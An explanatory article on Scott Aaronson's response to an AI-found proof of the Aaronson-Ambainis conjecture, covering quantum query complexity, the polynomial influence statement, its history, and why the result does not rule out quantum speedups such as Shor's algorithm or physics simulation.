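# Scott Aaronson's response to the AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

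## Quantum queries, random inputs and the conjecture

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a statement about polynomials that implies a limit on how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary computers when the input has no special pattern. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in the late 2000s. It stayed open until 6 November 2026, the date of Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Physical Superintelligence (PSI) is a startup whose research system found the proof with a model that Anthropic has not released. On 8 November, Aaronson (2026) welcomed the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* and objected to how some people on social media had interpreted it. His objection depends on the exact meanings of the technical terms "query", "random oracle" and "decision problem".

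Aaronson works on quantum computing and on computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. He earned his doctorate at Berkeley under Umesh Vazirani, according to Theory of Computing's *About the Authors*. At the top of his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, he keeps a line saying that quantum computers can't solve hard problems instantly by trying every solution at once. Ambainis, a professor at the University of Latvia, had the same doctoral supervisor. Much of his work concerns the minimum number of queries a quantum algorithm needs to solve a given problem.

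### Counting queries

The conjecture belongs to the black-box model, in which an algorithm has to answer a question about a hidden string of $N$ bits, $x_1, \dots, x_N$, each 0 or 1. The algorithm can only name a position and receive the bit there, which is called a query. Researchers count the number of queries the algorithm makes and ignore everything else it computes. They also call the hidden string an oracle, especially when it is too long for any computer to write down.

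Counting only queries leaves out the computation an algorithm does on what it has read. *Quantum Lower Bounds by Polynomials*, by Beals, Buhrman and colleagues, gives the example of factoring, where reading an $N$-bit number takes about $N$ queries and all the hard work comes afterwards. Theorists count queries anyway because they can often prove that every algorithm for a problem needs many queries, even when they can't prove that every algorithm needs a long time.

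An ordinary (classical) computer reads one bit of the input string per query. A quantum computer can hold many configurations in superposition, each with a complex number called its amplitude, and a single query acts on all of them. In one configuration the query looks up position 1, in another position 2, and so on. A single query still doesn't reveal the whole string, because the computation ends with a measurement, which yields one configuration at random, with probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. The designer of a quantum algorithm therefore has to arrange for the amplitudes of wrong answers to cancel.

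The advantage of quantum queries depends on the question. To find out whether an $N$-bit string contains a 1, a classical algorithm needs on the order of $N$ queries, while Lov Grover's quantum algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt{N}$, or roughly a thousand for a million bits. No quantum algorithm can do substantially better. To find out whether the number of 1s is odd, a quantum computer needs $N/2$ queries, half the classical number. Beals and colleagues showed that quantum computers reduce the number of queries needed to find out whether 1s are in the majority by at most a constant factor.

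### Promises and random inputs

The most famous exponential savings come from problems with a promise, a guarantee that the input has a special form. In period-finding, the core of Shor's factoring algorithm, the promise is that the input repeats. *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009) states that problems of this kind take about $\log N \log\log N$ quantum queries, against at least on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ classical ones. Inputs that satisfy such a promise are extremely rare. If a string of 1,000 bits repeats every 100 bits, its first 100 bits determine all the others, so the chance of producing such a string by flipping coins is one in $2^{900}$.

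At the other extreme, some problems have no promise, so the algorithm must handle every possible string. Beals and colleagues proved in 1998 that quantum algorithms for these problems can't use exponentially fewer queries than classical ones. If a quantum algorithm solves a yes-or-no problem of this kind with $T$ queries and a small chance of error, some classical algorithm solves it without error using at most a constant times $T^6$ queries.

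That leaves problems whose promise is so mild that a good share of all strings satisfies it. Aaronson and Ambainis point out that such a promise can help a quantum computer more than no promise at all, so the natural guess that it can't is wrong if taken literally. Their counterexample starts from Simon's problem, another problem with a rare hidden pattern. The yes-inputs are the strings that have the pattern, and the no-inputs are all strings that differ from every yes-input in at least a tenth of their bits. Together, the two groups cover nearly all strings. A quantum algorithm can tell them apart with only about $\log N$ queries, while a classical one needs at least about $\sqrt{N/\log N}$.

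But a classical algorithm that makes no queries and always outputs "no" is right on almost all of these inputs, because so few of them are yes-inputs. So the sensible version of the guess is about *most* inputs, and that is the version behind the conjecture. This is equivalent to considering a random input, with each bit set by a fair coin flip, because an algorithm that fails on one string in a thousand fails on a random string with probability one in a thousand. A random oracle is an oracle filled in this way. In 1998 Lance Fortnow and John Rogers asked whether quantum computers can outdo classical ones when both have access to a random oracle, and their question helped motivate the conjecture.

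The conjecture bears only on decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer, and not on search problems, which ask for a solution. "Does this string contain a 1?" is a decision problem, while "Name a position that holds a 1" is a search problem about the same string. The corresponding claim for search problems is false, as Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, an exposition of the new proof.

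### From quantum algorithms to polynomials

The 1998 paper also contains the result that turned the question about quantum computers into one about polynomials. After $T$ queries, the probability that a quantum algorithm outputs "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most $2T$. Since it is a probability, its values lie between 0 and 1. The degree of a polynomial is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, so $x_1x_2x_3 + x_4$ has degree 3. (Squares and higher powers never matter, because a bit equals its own square.)

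The argument of Beals and colleagues is short enough to follow in full. Before the first query the amplitudes do not depend on the input, which makes them polynomials of degree 0. The configurations come in pairs. A query to position $i$ swaps the two amplitudes of a pair if $x_i = 1$ and leaves them alone if $x_i = 0$. If they were $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the first of them becomes

$$(1 - x_i)\,\alpha + x_i\,\beta,$$

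and its degree has gone up by at most one. Between queries the computer only adds amplitudes together with fixed weights, which cannot raise the degree. So after $T$ queries every amplitude has degree at most $T$. The probability of a "yes" is a sum of squared sizes of amplitudes, and squaring doubles the degree.

Take the question whether two bits differ. A classical algorithm has to read both. A quantum algorithm needs one query, and its probability of outputting "yes" is

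$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2,$$

which equals 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. The degree is 2, exactly $2T$ for $T = 1$.

In that example the polynomial takes only the values 0 and 1, but in general it can also take values in between. On an input that violates the promise, a quantum algorithm may well output "yes" with probability 0.4, because it only has to be correct on inputs that satisfy the promise. These intermediate values are a large part of what made the conjecture hard.

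### The statement

Besides the degree, the conjecture involves two quantities. Both are averages, written $\mathbb{E}$, over all $2^N$ possible inputs $X$. The variance of a polynomial $p$ measures how far its values stray from their mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}[p] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(X) - \mathbb{E}[p])^2\big].$$

The influence of the $i$th bit measures how much that bit matters. Flip it, take the change in the value of $p$, square the change, and average:

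$$\operatorname{Inf}_i[p] = \mathbb{E}\big[(p(X) - p(X^i))^2\big],$$

where $X^i$ is $X$ with the $i$th bit flipped.

Physical Superintelligence illustrates this with a degree-2 polynomial in four bits, $0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$. Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is the square of that, 0.25. Flipping $x_3$ always changes the value by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping $x_1$ changes the value by 0.2 when $x_2$ is 1 and not at all otherwise, so the squared change averages 0.02. The influence of $x_2$ is also 0.02. The variance of the polynomial is 0.0725.

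The conjecture is this. Let $p$ be a polynomial of degree $d$ whose value lies between 0 and 1 on every input, and let its variance be at least $\varepsilon > 0$. Then some bit $i$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{Inf}_i[p] \ge \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{d}\right)^{O(1)}.$$

The $O(1)$ is a fixed exponent, the same for all such polynomials. Turturean (2026) proved in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, the paper behind PSI's announcement, that an exponent of 7 suffices. Aaronson states the conjecture more loosely on his blog, for polynomials of constant variance. The variance then drops out of the bound, and the claim is that some bit has influence at least one over a fixed power of $d$.

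For the four-bit polynomial, the guarantee is very weak: some bit must have an influence of at least $8 \times 10^{-11}$, while $x_4$ has an influence of 0.25. The, theorem is strong because its bound does not depend on $N$. Suppose a polynomial has the same degree and variance but depends on a trillion trillion bits. The influences of all the bits together cannot exceed the degree, so if they were equal, each would be at most about $2 \times 10^{-24}$. The theorem rules this out, because some bit must still have an influence of at least $8 \times 10^{-11}$.

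All the conditions are necessary. Let $p$ be 1 when most of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, with $N$ odd. Its variance is 1/4, the largest possible, but with 10,001 bits each bit has an influence below 1/100, and the influences shrink towards zero as $N$ grows. Turturean uses this majority function, which has high degree, to show that any such bound must involve the degree. If $p$ is not required to stay between 0 and 1, the claim fails even at degree 1, because the sum of the bits divided by $\sqrt{N}$ has variance 1/4 while every bit has influence $1/N$. The bound must also depend on the variance. The average of the bits has variance $1/(4N)$ and every bit has influence $1/N^2$, so the largest influence can be as small as a constant times the square of the variance.

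Mathematicians already knew two weaker results. The first covers only polynomials whose values are all 0 or 1, so it does not apply to quantum algorithms, whose probabilities can lie in between. It follows from an older bound and a theorem that Ryan O'Donnell, Michael Saks, Oded Schramm and Rocco Servedio proved in 2005. Aaronson and Ambainis derived the second from work by Irit Dinur and three co-authors. It covers all the polynomials in the conjecture but guarantees an influence of only $\varepsilon^3/2^{O(d)}$, which shrinks exponentially as the degree $d$ rises. The open problem was to replace the exponential with a fixed power of $d$.

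The conjecture implies that, on most inputs, a classical algorithm can estimate the probability that a $T$-query quantum algorithm outputs "yes", using a number of queries polynomial in $T$. So when a substantial fraction of all strings satisfies the promise of a decision problem, a quantum algorithm can have a superpolynomial advantage in queries only on a small minority of those strings, as in the counterexample built from Simon's problem.

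### Why the dates differ

Physical Superintelligence describes the conjecture as open since 2008, while Aaronson writes that he and Ambainis posed it in 2009. Turturean traces it to a lecture that Aaronson gave in 2008 at the Banff International Research Station in Canada, on solving old problems in quantum computing "using only Fourier analysis". The first preprint followed in November 2009, and the journal *Theory of Computing* published the paper in 2014. The conjecture is Conjecture 6 in the preprint and Conjecture 1.7 in the journal, and mathematicians who cite it by number usually use the journal's number.

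In an early version of the paper, Aaronson and Ambainis defined influence by the absolute change in $p$ instead of the squared change. A colleague, Bačkurs, found an error in their derivation of the consequences for quantum algorithms. Aaronson and Ambainis fixed it by switching to squares and showed that the two forms of the conjecture are equivalent.

An older claim is that a classical algorithm can imitate any quantum algorithm on most inputs with at most polynomially more queries. Blanc and colleagues call this the simulation conjecture. Aaronson and Ambainis label it folklore and say they had known of it since about 1999. They added the conjecture about polynomials and proved that it implies the older one. The earlier date probably explains why Blanc and his co-authors, in a comment that PSI quotes, spoke of a "decades-old conjecture", which fits a claim from 1999 better than one from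 2008. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, first use the name "Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture" for an equivalent form of the simulation conjecture. They treat the statement about polynomials as a stronger variant, which they prove in an appendix.

### November 2026

PSI had told Aaronson about the proof several weeks in advance, and he kept it secret until the company went public.

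- **6 November:** PSI published its announcement. Huffstutler and colleagues give the same date for Turturean's 60-page preprint.
- **8 November:** Aaronson published his blog post.
- **9 November:** He revised it. At the top there is now a four-point plain-language summary, with an apology for not having included it earlier.
- **10 November:** This is the date on both the exposition by Blanc and his co-authors and the short second proof by Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder. The exposition was online slightly sooner, since Aaronson's revised post already links to a copy.

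## What Aaronson wrote

Aaronson published the post on 8 November, though some accounts date it to 10 November. When he revised it, he added a "For Dummies" summary above the main text, which introduces polynomials and complexity classes in its second paragraph. The last of the summary's four lines is a joke, and the other three are true but so compressed that a newcomer could easily misread them.

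### The summary

Aaronson starts by confirming that an AI solved a big open problem about quantum computing. The AI is PSI's research system, running what he calls an internal Claude model (Claude is Anthropic's family of models). He doesn't explain how much the model, the software around it and the people at PSI each contributed. The statement the system proved is about polynomials and doesn't mention quantum computers. Older theorems by Beals and colleagues and by Aaronson and Ambainis, which humans proved without AI, connect it to quantum computing.

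He goes on to deny that the result rules out quantum supremacy or changes how anyone builds quantum computers. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos had just told his followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem concerns how many times an algorithm looks at its input and doesn't involve qubits, noise or error correction, so it gives engineers no reason to change their designs.

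Aaronson had already defended the existing quantum supremacy experiments in July, in a post in the *Archive for the ‘Quantum’ Category* (2026) of his blog. He disputed the philosopher Amit Hagar's claim that classical methods caught up with every flagship demonstration but one within eighteen months. In the sampling experiments, a quantum computer runs a random circuit and outputs samples from the resulting distribution. Aaronson thinks these experiments became too hard for existing classical computers to match about two years ago, barring a breakthrough in classical algorithms. He conceded that checking the samples seems to be as hard for a classical computer as faking them. The new theorem doesn't apply to these experiments because they don't involve answering a yes-or-no question about a random oracle.

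The line about supremacy is slightly too strong on its own. Aaronson says in the body of the post that the theorem does rule out one type of quantum supremacy. He describes it in the next line of the summary as a superpolynomial advantage over classical algorithms in answering a yes-or-no question about "exponentially many *random* bits".

"Exponentially many" means exponential in the length of an address. If an algorithm names positions with 300-bit addresses, the oracle holds $2^{300}$ bits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no computer could read them all. An algorithm is efficient in this setting if its number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the address length. Before November it was conceivable that some yes-or-no question about such oracles took polynomially many quantum queries but vastly more classical ones, even on typical oracles. Most specialists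 didn't believe this, and the proof showed that they were right.

Aaronson omits two qualifications here for brevity. "Faster" means with fewer queries rather than in less time, and the classical algorithm only has to match the quantum one on most inputs. Both matter when he restates the result in terms of complexity classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that classical computers can solve in polynomial time, and BQP contains those that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. He writes that there is now no hope of separating the two relative to a random oracle without proving that they differ, "or something of the kind", in a world with no oracle. Researchers usually separate two classes relative to an oracle by showing that one kind of algorithm needs far more queries than the other, but the result rules out that method for P and BQP with a random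 oracle.

In the last line, Aaronson tells readers that his prediction, the conjecture itself, was right and that they should listen to him more in future. By his own account, though, his record is mixed. In 2007, he and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with the right classical oracle could efficiently carry out every possible quantum operation. An OpenAI model proved in October that it could, which he called "the opposite of what most of us expected" in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

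Aaronson thinks he did worse on AI. In September, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for decades, had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization and that he had been wrong. A year earlier, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Aaronson had reported that AI could help him prove oracle separations between quantum complexity classes, work closely related to his conjecture. He thought it could get a researcher unstuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper". The AI proof of his conjecture came fourteen months after that passage, but he had been describing the models available when he wrote it, not making a forecast.

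### Why this result got a post

By November, AI systems were solving open problems so quickly that Aaronson had given up writing about each one. He made an exception for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture because it carries his name and he cared about the answer.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was at least the third of Aaronson's problems to be resolved since the summer. In August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he reported that Frederic Koehler and Pui Kuen Leung had announced a proof of a conjecture he and Alex Arkhipov made 16 years earlier. It says that the permanent of a random matrix, a relative of the determinant, isn't too tightly concentrated around zero. Koehler and Leung acknowledged discussing ideas with ChatGPT. The question Aaronson had asked with Kuperberg was resolved in October.

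Aaronson had been embarrassed over the conjecture once before, when he publicized a claimed proof that turned out to be fallacious. In 2019 he wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein said they had proved the conjecture. Their 19-page preprint was titled "Quantum Speedups Need Structure", a riff on the title of his own paper with Ambainis. Aaronson hadn't studied the preprint carefully, but he was encouraged that its argument covered every earlier result he knew a proof would have to cover.

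In 2026 Aaronson again wrote before he had understood the proof. He says so, and says he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. This time he could point to a computer-checked version and to specialists who had already worked through the argument. He leaves most of the explaining to them and to PSI, because he thought PSI's announcement was written well enough that he didn't need to add much.

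PSI had told Aaronson about the proof in confidence, which raises the question of whether he has a financial interest in the company. In July he announced that he and his brother would start making small investments in startups, including ones in AI and quantum computing. He promised to disclose any position that presents a clear conflict of interest when he blogs about a company. He disclosed no such position in PSI or Anthropic in the November post.

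### What the conjecture was for

Aaronson and Ambainis wanted the statement about polynomials because of a theorem they proved about it, and Aaronson sketches the proof in the post. If a quantum algorithm makes $T$ queries, its probability $p$ of outputting "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ in the bits of the input. The classical algorithm imitates the quantum one as follows.

1. If $p$ varies appreciably, some bit has an influence of at least one over a fixed power of $T$. Read that bit.
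2. Substitute its value into $p$. The result is a polynomial in the remaining bits. Its degree is no higher than before and its values still lie between 0 and 1, so the conjecture applies to it as well.
3. Repeat until the polynomial hardly varies. Its average is then close to the quantum algorithm's probability of "yes" for most settings of the bits still unread.

Finding the influential bit costs no queries. Influence is an average over all possible inputs, so anyone who knows the quantum algorithm can in principle work it out without looking at the actual string. (It may take an enormous amount of computation, which the black-box model ignores.)

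The influences of all the bits add up to at most the degree. Reading a bit removes its influence from that total and leaves the other influences unchanged on average. So if every bit read has an influence of at least one over a fixed power of $T$, the procedure stops after a number of queries that is, on average, at most polynomial in $T$.

PSI's four-bit example, $0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$, shows the procedure on a small scale. The influences add up to 0.30, and $x_4$ accounts for 0.25 of that. Suppose the classical algorithm reads $x_4$ and finds a 1. What remains is

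$$0.6 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3,$$

with a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.0725. Its average is 0.7 and its values run from 0.6 to 0.9. After one query the classical algorithm can therefore output 0.7 and be off by at most 0.2, whatever the other three bits are.

This is also why the older bound on influence, which shrinks exponentially with the degree, could not rule out an exponential quantum advantage. With influences that small, the same argument shows only that exponentially many queries are enough for the classical algorithm.

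### An expected answer to a central question

The polynomial problem attracted people who had little interest in quantum computers. Aaronson writes that graduate students and experts in Fourier analysis (here, breaking a function of many bits into simple components) built whole research programs around it. He is "both proud and sorry" to report this, presumably because they spent years on a problem that an AI system then solved. They proved many special cases, a couple as late as August 2026. Aaronson even persuaded Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, to spend an hour or two on the problem during a visit to UCLA.

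Aaronson calls the full conjecture one of the last open problems in quantum query complexity that everyone seemed to agree was centrally important. PSI's announcement cites papers from 2024 and 2026 to the same effect. Aaronson also says that most experts already believed the conjecture was true. He doesn't directly address why a proof still mattered, but his posts from these months help to explain it.

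The theorem fills a gap between two cases that theorists already understood, problems with a promise that few inputs satisfy and problems with no promise. Without a promise, the remaining question was how large the polynomial saving could be. When Aaronson took up that question in 1998, the best possible exponent relative to randomized classical algorithms was known to be between 2 and 6. Researchers later narrowed the range to between 3 and 4, and Aaronson reports that a result in OpenAI's October release settles it at 4. The large question still open was how quantum algorithms behave on typical inputs, and until this November theorists could only offer opinions about it.

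Expert opinion was also unreliable in 2026. On 5 October Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model, refuted two conjectures about half a century old. One concerned how fast computers can find three numbers in a list that sum to zero, and the other how fast they can find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Later that month an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that a standard problem about logical constraints takes exponential time in the worst case. Aaronson heard the news from his students and added it to a post that now appears on the same page as *Podcast about the Topic* (2026).

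In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson says the refutation had also lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are nevertheless hard to solve. After that refutation, it was significant that the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, another widely shared belief, held up, especially since similar claims are false. The corresponding claim for search problems fails, and so does the literal claim that a mild promise can't help a quantum computer.

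Aaronson was surprised not to find the conjecture in OpenAI's October release, which he calls the "Mathocalypse" and which contained results on 372 open problems. He assumes that OpenAI tried it, and he wonders whether it was really so much harder than the problems on the list. Its absence is weak evidence that it was. According to Aaronson, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it solved roughly one in ten in a single attempt of about three hours. A problem could easily go unsolved without being exceptionally hard. The years that human specialists spent on the conjecture are better evidence of its difficulty.

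### Four feelings

Near the end of the post, Aaronson writes that he feels satisfied, awestruck, disappointed and fatigued. He compares his state with that of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. The conjecture is that, for systems of simple equations with many variables, finding an assignment that satisfies just 1% of the equations is intractable in general, even when some assignment satisfies 99% of them. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture.

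Aaronson recounts that on the first night she texted him that the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help and felt like the work of someone on psychedelics. She then spent weeks working through it with Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture, and other colleagues. For the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, Blanc and his co-authors had a readable exposition online within days of the announcement. Aaronson was pleased to have been, for once, "100% right about something", but she had more to feel vindicated about, because many of her colleagues had doubted that the Unique Games Conjecture was true.

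Aaronson is disappointed that humans didn't find a proof first, and he thinks they very likely would have found one with more time. In August, while teaching theoretical computer science to 11- and 12-year-olds at a camp, he had asked himself whether he would even want a solution to P versus NP if getting it meant destroying mathematics as something people do and pass on to curious children. He called 2026 "pretty clearly the last year" of research in the style he had known. By mid-September, he expected to prove any further theorems only for enjoyment or edification, not because anyone needed him to.

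Aaronson still did not oppose the companies' solving open problems. When a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, he called it untenable to ask that nobody use AI on such problems. He argued that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, including a hated corporation, and that the group had offered no reason why holding back would serve the public and not just mathematicians' careers. He ends the November post by congratulating PSI, the two people who led its effort, and Claude.

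Aaronson describes his fatigue with images he had been using for a month. "Aladdin's cave" is from his post of 7 October, and the "endless buffet" is from his note on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. He complains of having no time to digest the results, not of being bored by them. He returned to this on 20 November, after Anthropic models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expected to take years. The proof of his own conjecture is easier to digest by comparison.

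Aaronson expressed fear in most of what he wrote that autumn, though he didn't include it in the November list. In September he described putting his children to bed with a feeling in the pit of his stomach about what future they could have, and he judged that the singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or prediction, had already begun. On 24 November he had just learned that Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which theorists had regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself since the late 1970s. He was drinking wine and hoping that the "terrifying rollercoaster" would end in a world his family would be glad to live in. The post of 8 November is calmer than either. In it, he found it almost comforting that people on social media were misinterpreting a quantum computing result, because that problem was familiar.

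Aaronson gives his awe a single line on 8 November, but it dominates his post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). He describes sitting at dinner with friends the night before, phones out, waiting for the companies to upload the next paper, as if the clouds had parted above Mount Sinai. OpenAI had just proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that it was 2. For the first time, he felt that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. After five days, the Riemann hypothesis already felt to him like last week's news. He doesn't mention the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in any of these three later posts.

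## The claim that quantum supremacy is dead

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, told his 137,000 followers on X that because of the new proof "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead." Aaronson uses this post as his example of the misconceptions about the result that Ashley Montanaro had reported there. Montanaro is a professor of quantum computation at the University of Bristol and, according to *Ashley Montanaro's homepage*, spends most of his time at Phasecraft, a quantum software startup he co-founded. He therefore has a commercial interest in the field, but he also knows the conjecture well, having proved it in 2012 for polynomials whose Fourier components are all equally strong, one of the special cases that Blanc and colleagues list.

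Aaronson accuses Domingos of intellectual dishonesty, writing that Domingos knows, or could easily find out, what the theorem really rules out. He adds that he is now disinclined to take Domingos seriously about anything. Domingos doesn't appear to have replied in public. Antipov (2026) made a similar but milder claim to Domingos's for Russian readers in *20 лет без ответа, 3 дня работы ИИ*, whose headline says a neural network destroyed the myth that quantum computers are all-powerful.

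The physicist John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012 for using controlled quantum systems to perform tasks that ordinary digital computers can't. One such task is enough to achieve it, so a theorem could rule out quantum supremacy only by covering every task a quantum computer might perform. This theorem covers only yes-or-no questions about typical strings.

### A stronger version of the claim

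The line from Domingos's post contains no argument. The reconstruction below is probably the best case for it, but he is not known to have argued it.

Investors in quantum computing hope for a machine that speeds up computation in general. Only exponential speedups are likely to matter in practice, because error correction adds so much overhead to each quantum step that smaller speedups may never make up for it. On typical inputs, which have no special pattern, the theorem rules out exponential reductions in the number of queries needed to answer yes-or-no questions. The remaining exceptions are few, and most depend on unusual structure. A quantum computer would then be a specialised instrument rather than the generally faster computer investors hope for.

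Aaronson himself holds much of this view. In *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* (2022), he calls the list of exponential speedups "smaller and more specialized than many people would like". It includes factoring and related problems, simulating quantum physics, estimating a certain quantity for knots, and a few very special problems in machine learning. Researchers had hoped for much more from machine learning, but in 2018 Ewin Tang, an undergraduate working with Aaronson, found a classical algorithm only polynomially slower than one of the celebrated quantum ones, and others extended her method to more of them. A quantum algorithm has to concentrate amplitude on the right answer without its designer knowing which answer that is, and this seems to work only for problems with some unusual property, which Aaronson describes as a "law of conservation of weirdness".

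The weakness of the reconstructed argument is that the proof did not shorten the list. Anyone who thought the list was too short to justify the investment had the same reason to think so in October.

It is also debatable how narrow the field of quantum advantage is. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Vast World of Quantum Advantage*, include gains in measurement precision as well as computing speed, though they warn that genuine advantages are hard to tell from illusions.

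### Factoring

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding out how often a certain sequence repeats. To factor 21, take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 21. The remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, and then 1 again, so the sequence repeats every six steps. It follows that

$$2^6 - 1 = (2^3 - 1)(2^3 + 1) = 7 \times 9$$

is a multiple of 21. The largest number that divides both 7 and 21 is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21 is 3. Those are the factors.

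For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is usually far too long to find by writing out the sequence. The quantum algorithm finds it in four steps.

1. It puts a huge range of exponents into an equal superposition and computes the remainder for all of them.
2. It measures the remainder. Only the exponents that give this remainder stay in the superposition, and they are spaced exactly one period apart.
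3. It applies the quantum Fourier transform, an operation that recombines the amplitudes so that they cancel for almost every outcome. They reinforce each other only near multiples of the size of the range divided by the period.
4. It measures again. A classical computer works out the period from the result, if necessary after a few repetitions.

Aaronson points out that the theorem doesn't affect this, because the sequence of remainders is periodic and therefore far from random. The classical algorithm that the theorem guarantees may fail on a small fraction of all strings, and periodic strings are so rare that it could fail on every one of them.

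Shor's algorithm keeps its quantum speedup despite the proof because its input is structured. It doesn't matter that factoring is a search problem, since a factor can be found through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this number have a factor between 2 and 1,000?", that each halve the range. Shor's algorithm can answer every one.

Real factoring is hard because of the computation, not the queries. Nobody has proved that classical computers can't factor quickly. If someone found a fast classical method, Shor's speedup would disappear, but the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture doesn't make such a discovery any more likely.

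For now the obstacle is hardware. *Quantum computers outperform classical ones, with results you can trust* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that existing machines either can't run the algorithms with established speedups or can run only simplified versions, which classical computers can also handle. According to *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026), breaking real encryption would take a few thousand logical qubits (qubits that error correction keeps reliable) and billions of operations on them. Hangleiter thinks this goal is quickly coming within reach.

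### Simulating physics and chemistry

A full description of 50 interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes $2^{50}$ amplitudes, about a million billion. A quantum computer can hold the same state in 50 qubits. To predict how the system changes, physicists use an operator $H$, the Hamiltonian, which encodes the energies and forces. It is usually a sum of terms $H_1 + \dots + H_m$ that each involve only a few particles. Carrying out the change over a time $t$ in one go is difficult, so the quantum computer applies the terms one after another for a short time $t/r$ and repeats the whole round $r$ times:

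$$e^{-iHt} \approx \left(e^{-iH_1t/r} \cdots e^{-iH_mt/r}\right)^r.$$

The approximation improves as $r$ grows. For ordinary forces, the number of operations grows only polynomially with the number of particles. At the end, the computer measures the quantity the physicist wants to know, such as the energy or the magnetisation.

The input to this calculation is a short list of particles and forces, which a classical computer can read almost immediately. The known general classical methods take exponential time to work out the consequences, so a limit on queries is irrelevant. Aaronson says that simulation "generally" doesn't depend on oracles, and he is right to hedge, because some methods do treat the table of numbers that defines $H$ as an oracle. But physical laws determine those numbers, which look nothing like random bits.

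This matters for the "dream" because simulation was Richard Feynman's original reason for proposing quantum computers. In 2022, Aaronson still thought simulation was probably the best hope for an economically useful application.

It is less clear whether existing machines already have an advantage here. *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reported in July that researchers using an IBM machine said they had outpaced classical computers at useful computations in three experiments and had challenged others to prove them wrong. Three weeks later, *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (Hernández, 2026) compared a classical computation with a quantum annealer, a special-purpose machine that looks for low-energy states. The classical computation was more accurate for some models of disordered magnets. (Tensor networks are compact classical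 descriptions of quantum states, and they work best when the particles aren't too strongly entangled.) Results like that are a reasonable basis for doubting particular claims of advantage, but they come from improvements in classical simulation and would have been just as damaging if the conjecture had been false.

### A search problem with a random oracle

The case that comes closest to the theorem is a search problem that Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry published in 2022. The oracle is a random function $f$ that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of $n$ bits. The task is to find $n$ strings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with

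$$f(x_1) = \dots = f(x_n) = 0,$$

which on its own would be easy, since half of all strings qualify. But the strings, joined end to end, must also form a codeword of a particular error-correcting code. Such a code is a list of permitted long strings that differ from one another in many places, so that a receiver can repair a damaged message.

Each codeword has a one in $2^n$ chance of meeting the condition on $f$. The code contains far more than $2^n$ codewords, so there are plenty of solutions, but a classical algorithm can't find one efficiently. It can collect many strings with $f(x) = 0$, but Yamakawa and Zhandry chose a code in which very few codewords consist mostly of strings from any such collection. Any codeword the algorithm proposes will almost certainly contain many strings it has never looked up, and each of those has only an even chance of satisfying $f(x) = 0$.

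The quantum algorithm starts with two easily prepared superpositions. One contains all lists of $n$ strings that satisfy $f(x) = 0$, whether or not they form a codeword, and the other contains all codewords. To get the overlap between them, the algorithm applies the quantum Fourier transform to both superpositions and adds the results. The sum looks like a codeword from a related code with errors added. The algorithm then runs an error-correction procedure on the entire superposition to separate the errors from the codeword. After it reverses the transform, nearly all the amplitude is on codewords that solve the problem, and a measurement returns one of them.

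Yamakawa and Zhandry proved that a quantum algorithm can do this with polynomially many queries, while any classical algorithm needs exponentially many. The input is completely random, so the problem falls outside the theorem only because it requires a solution instead of a yes-or-no answer.

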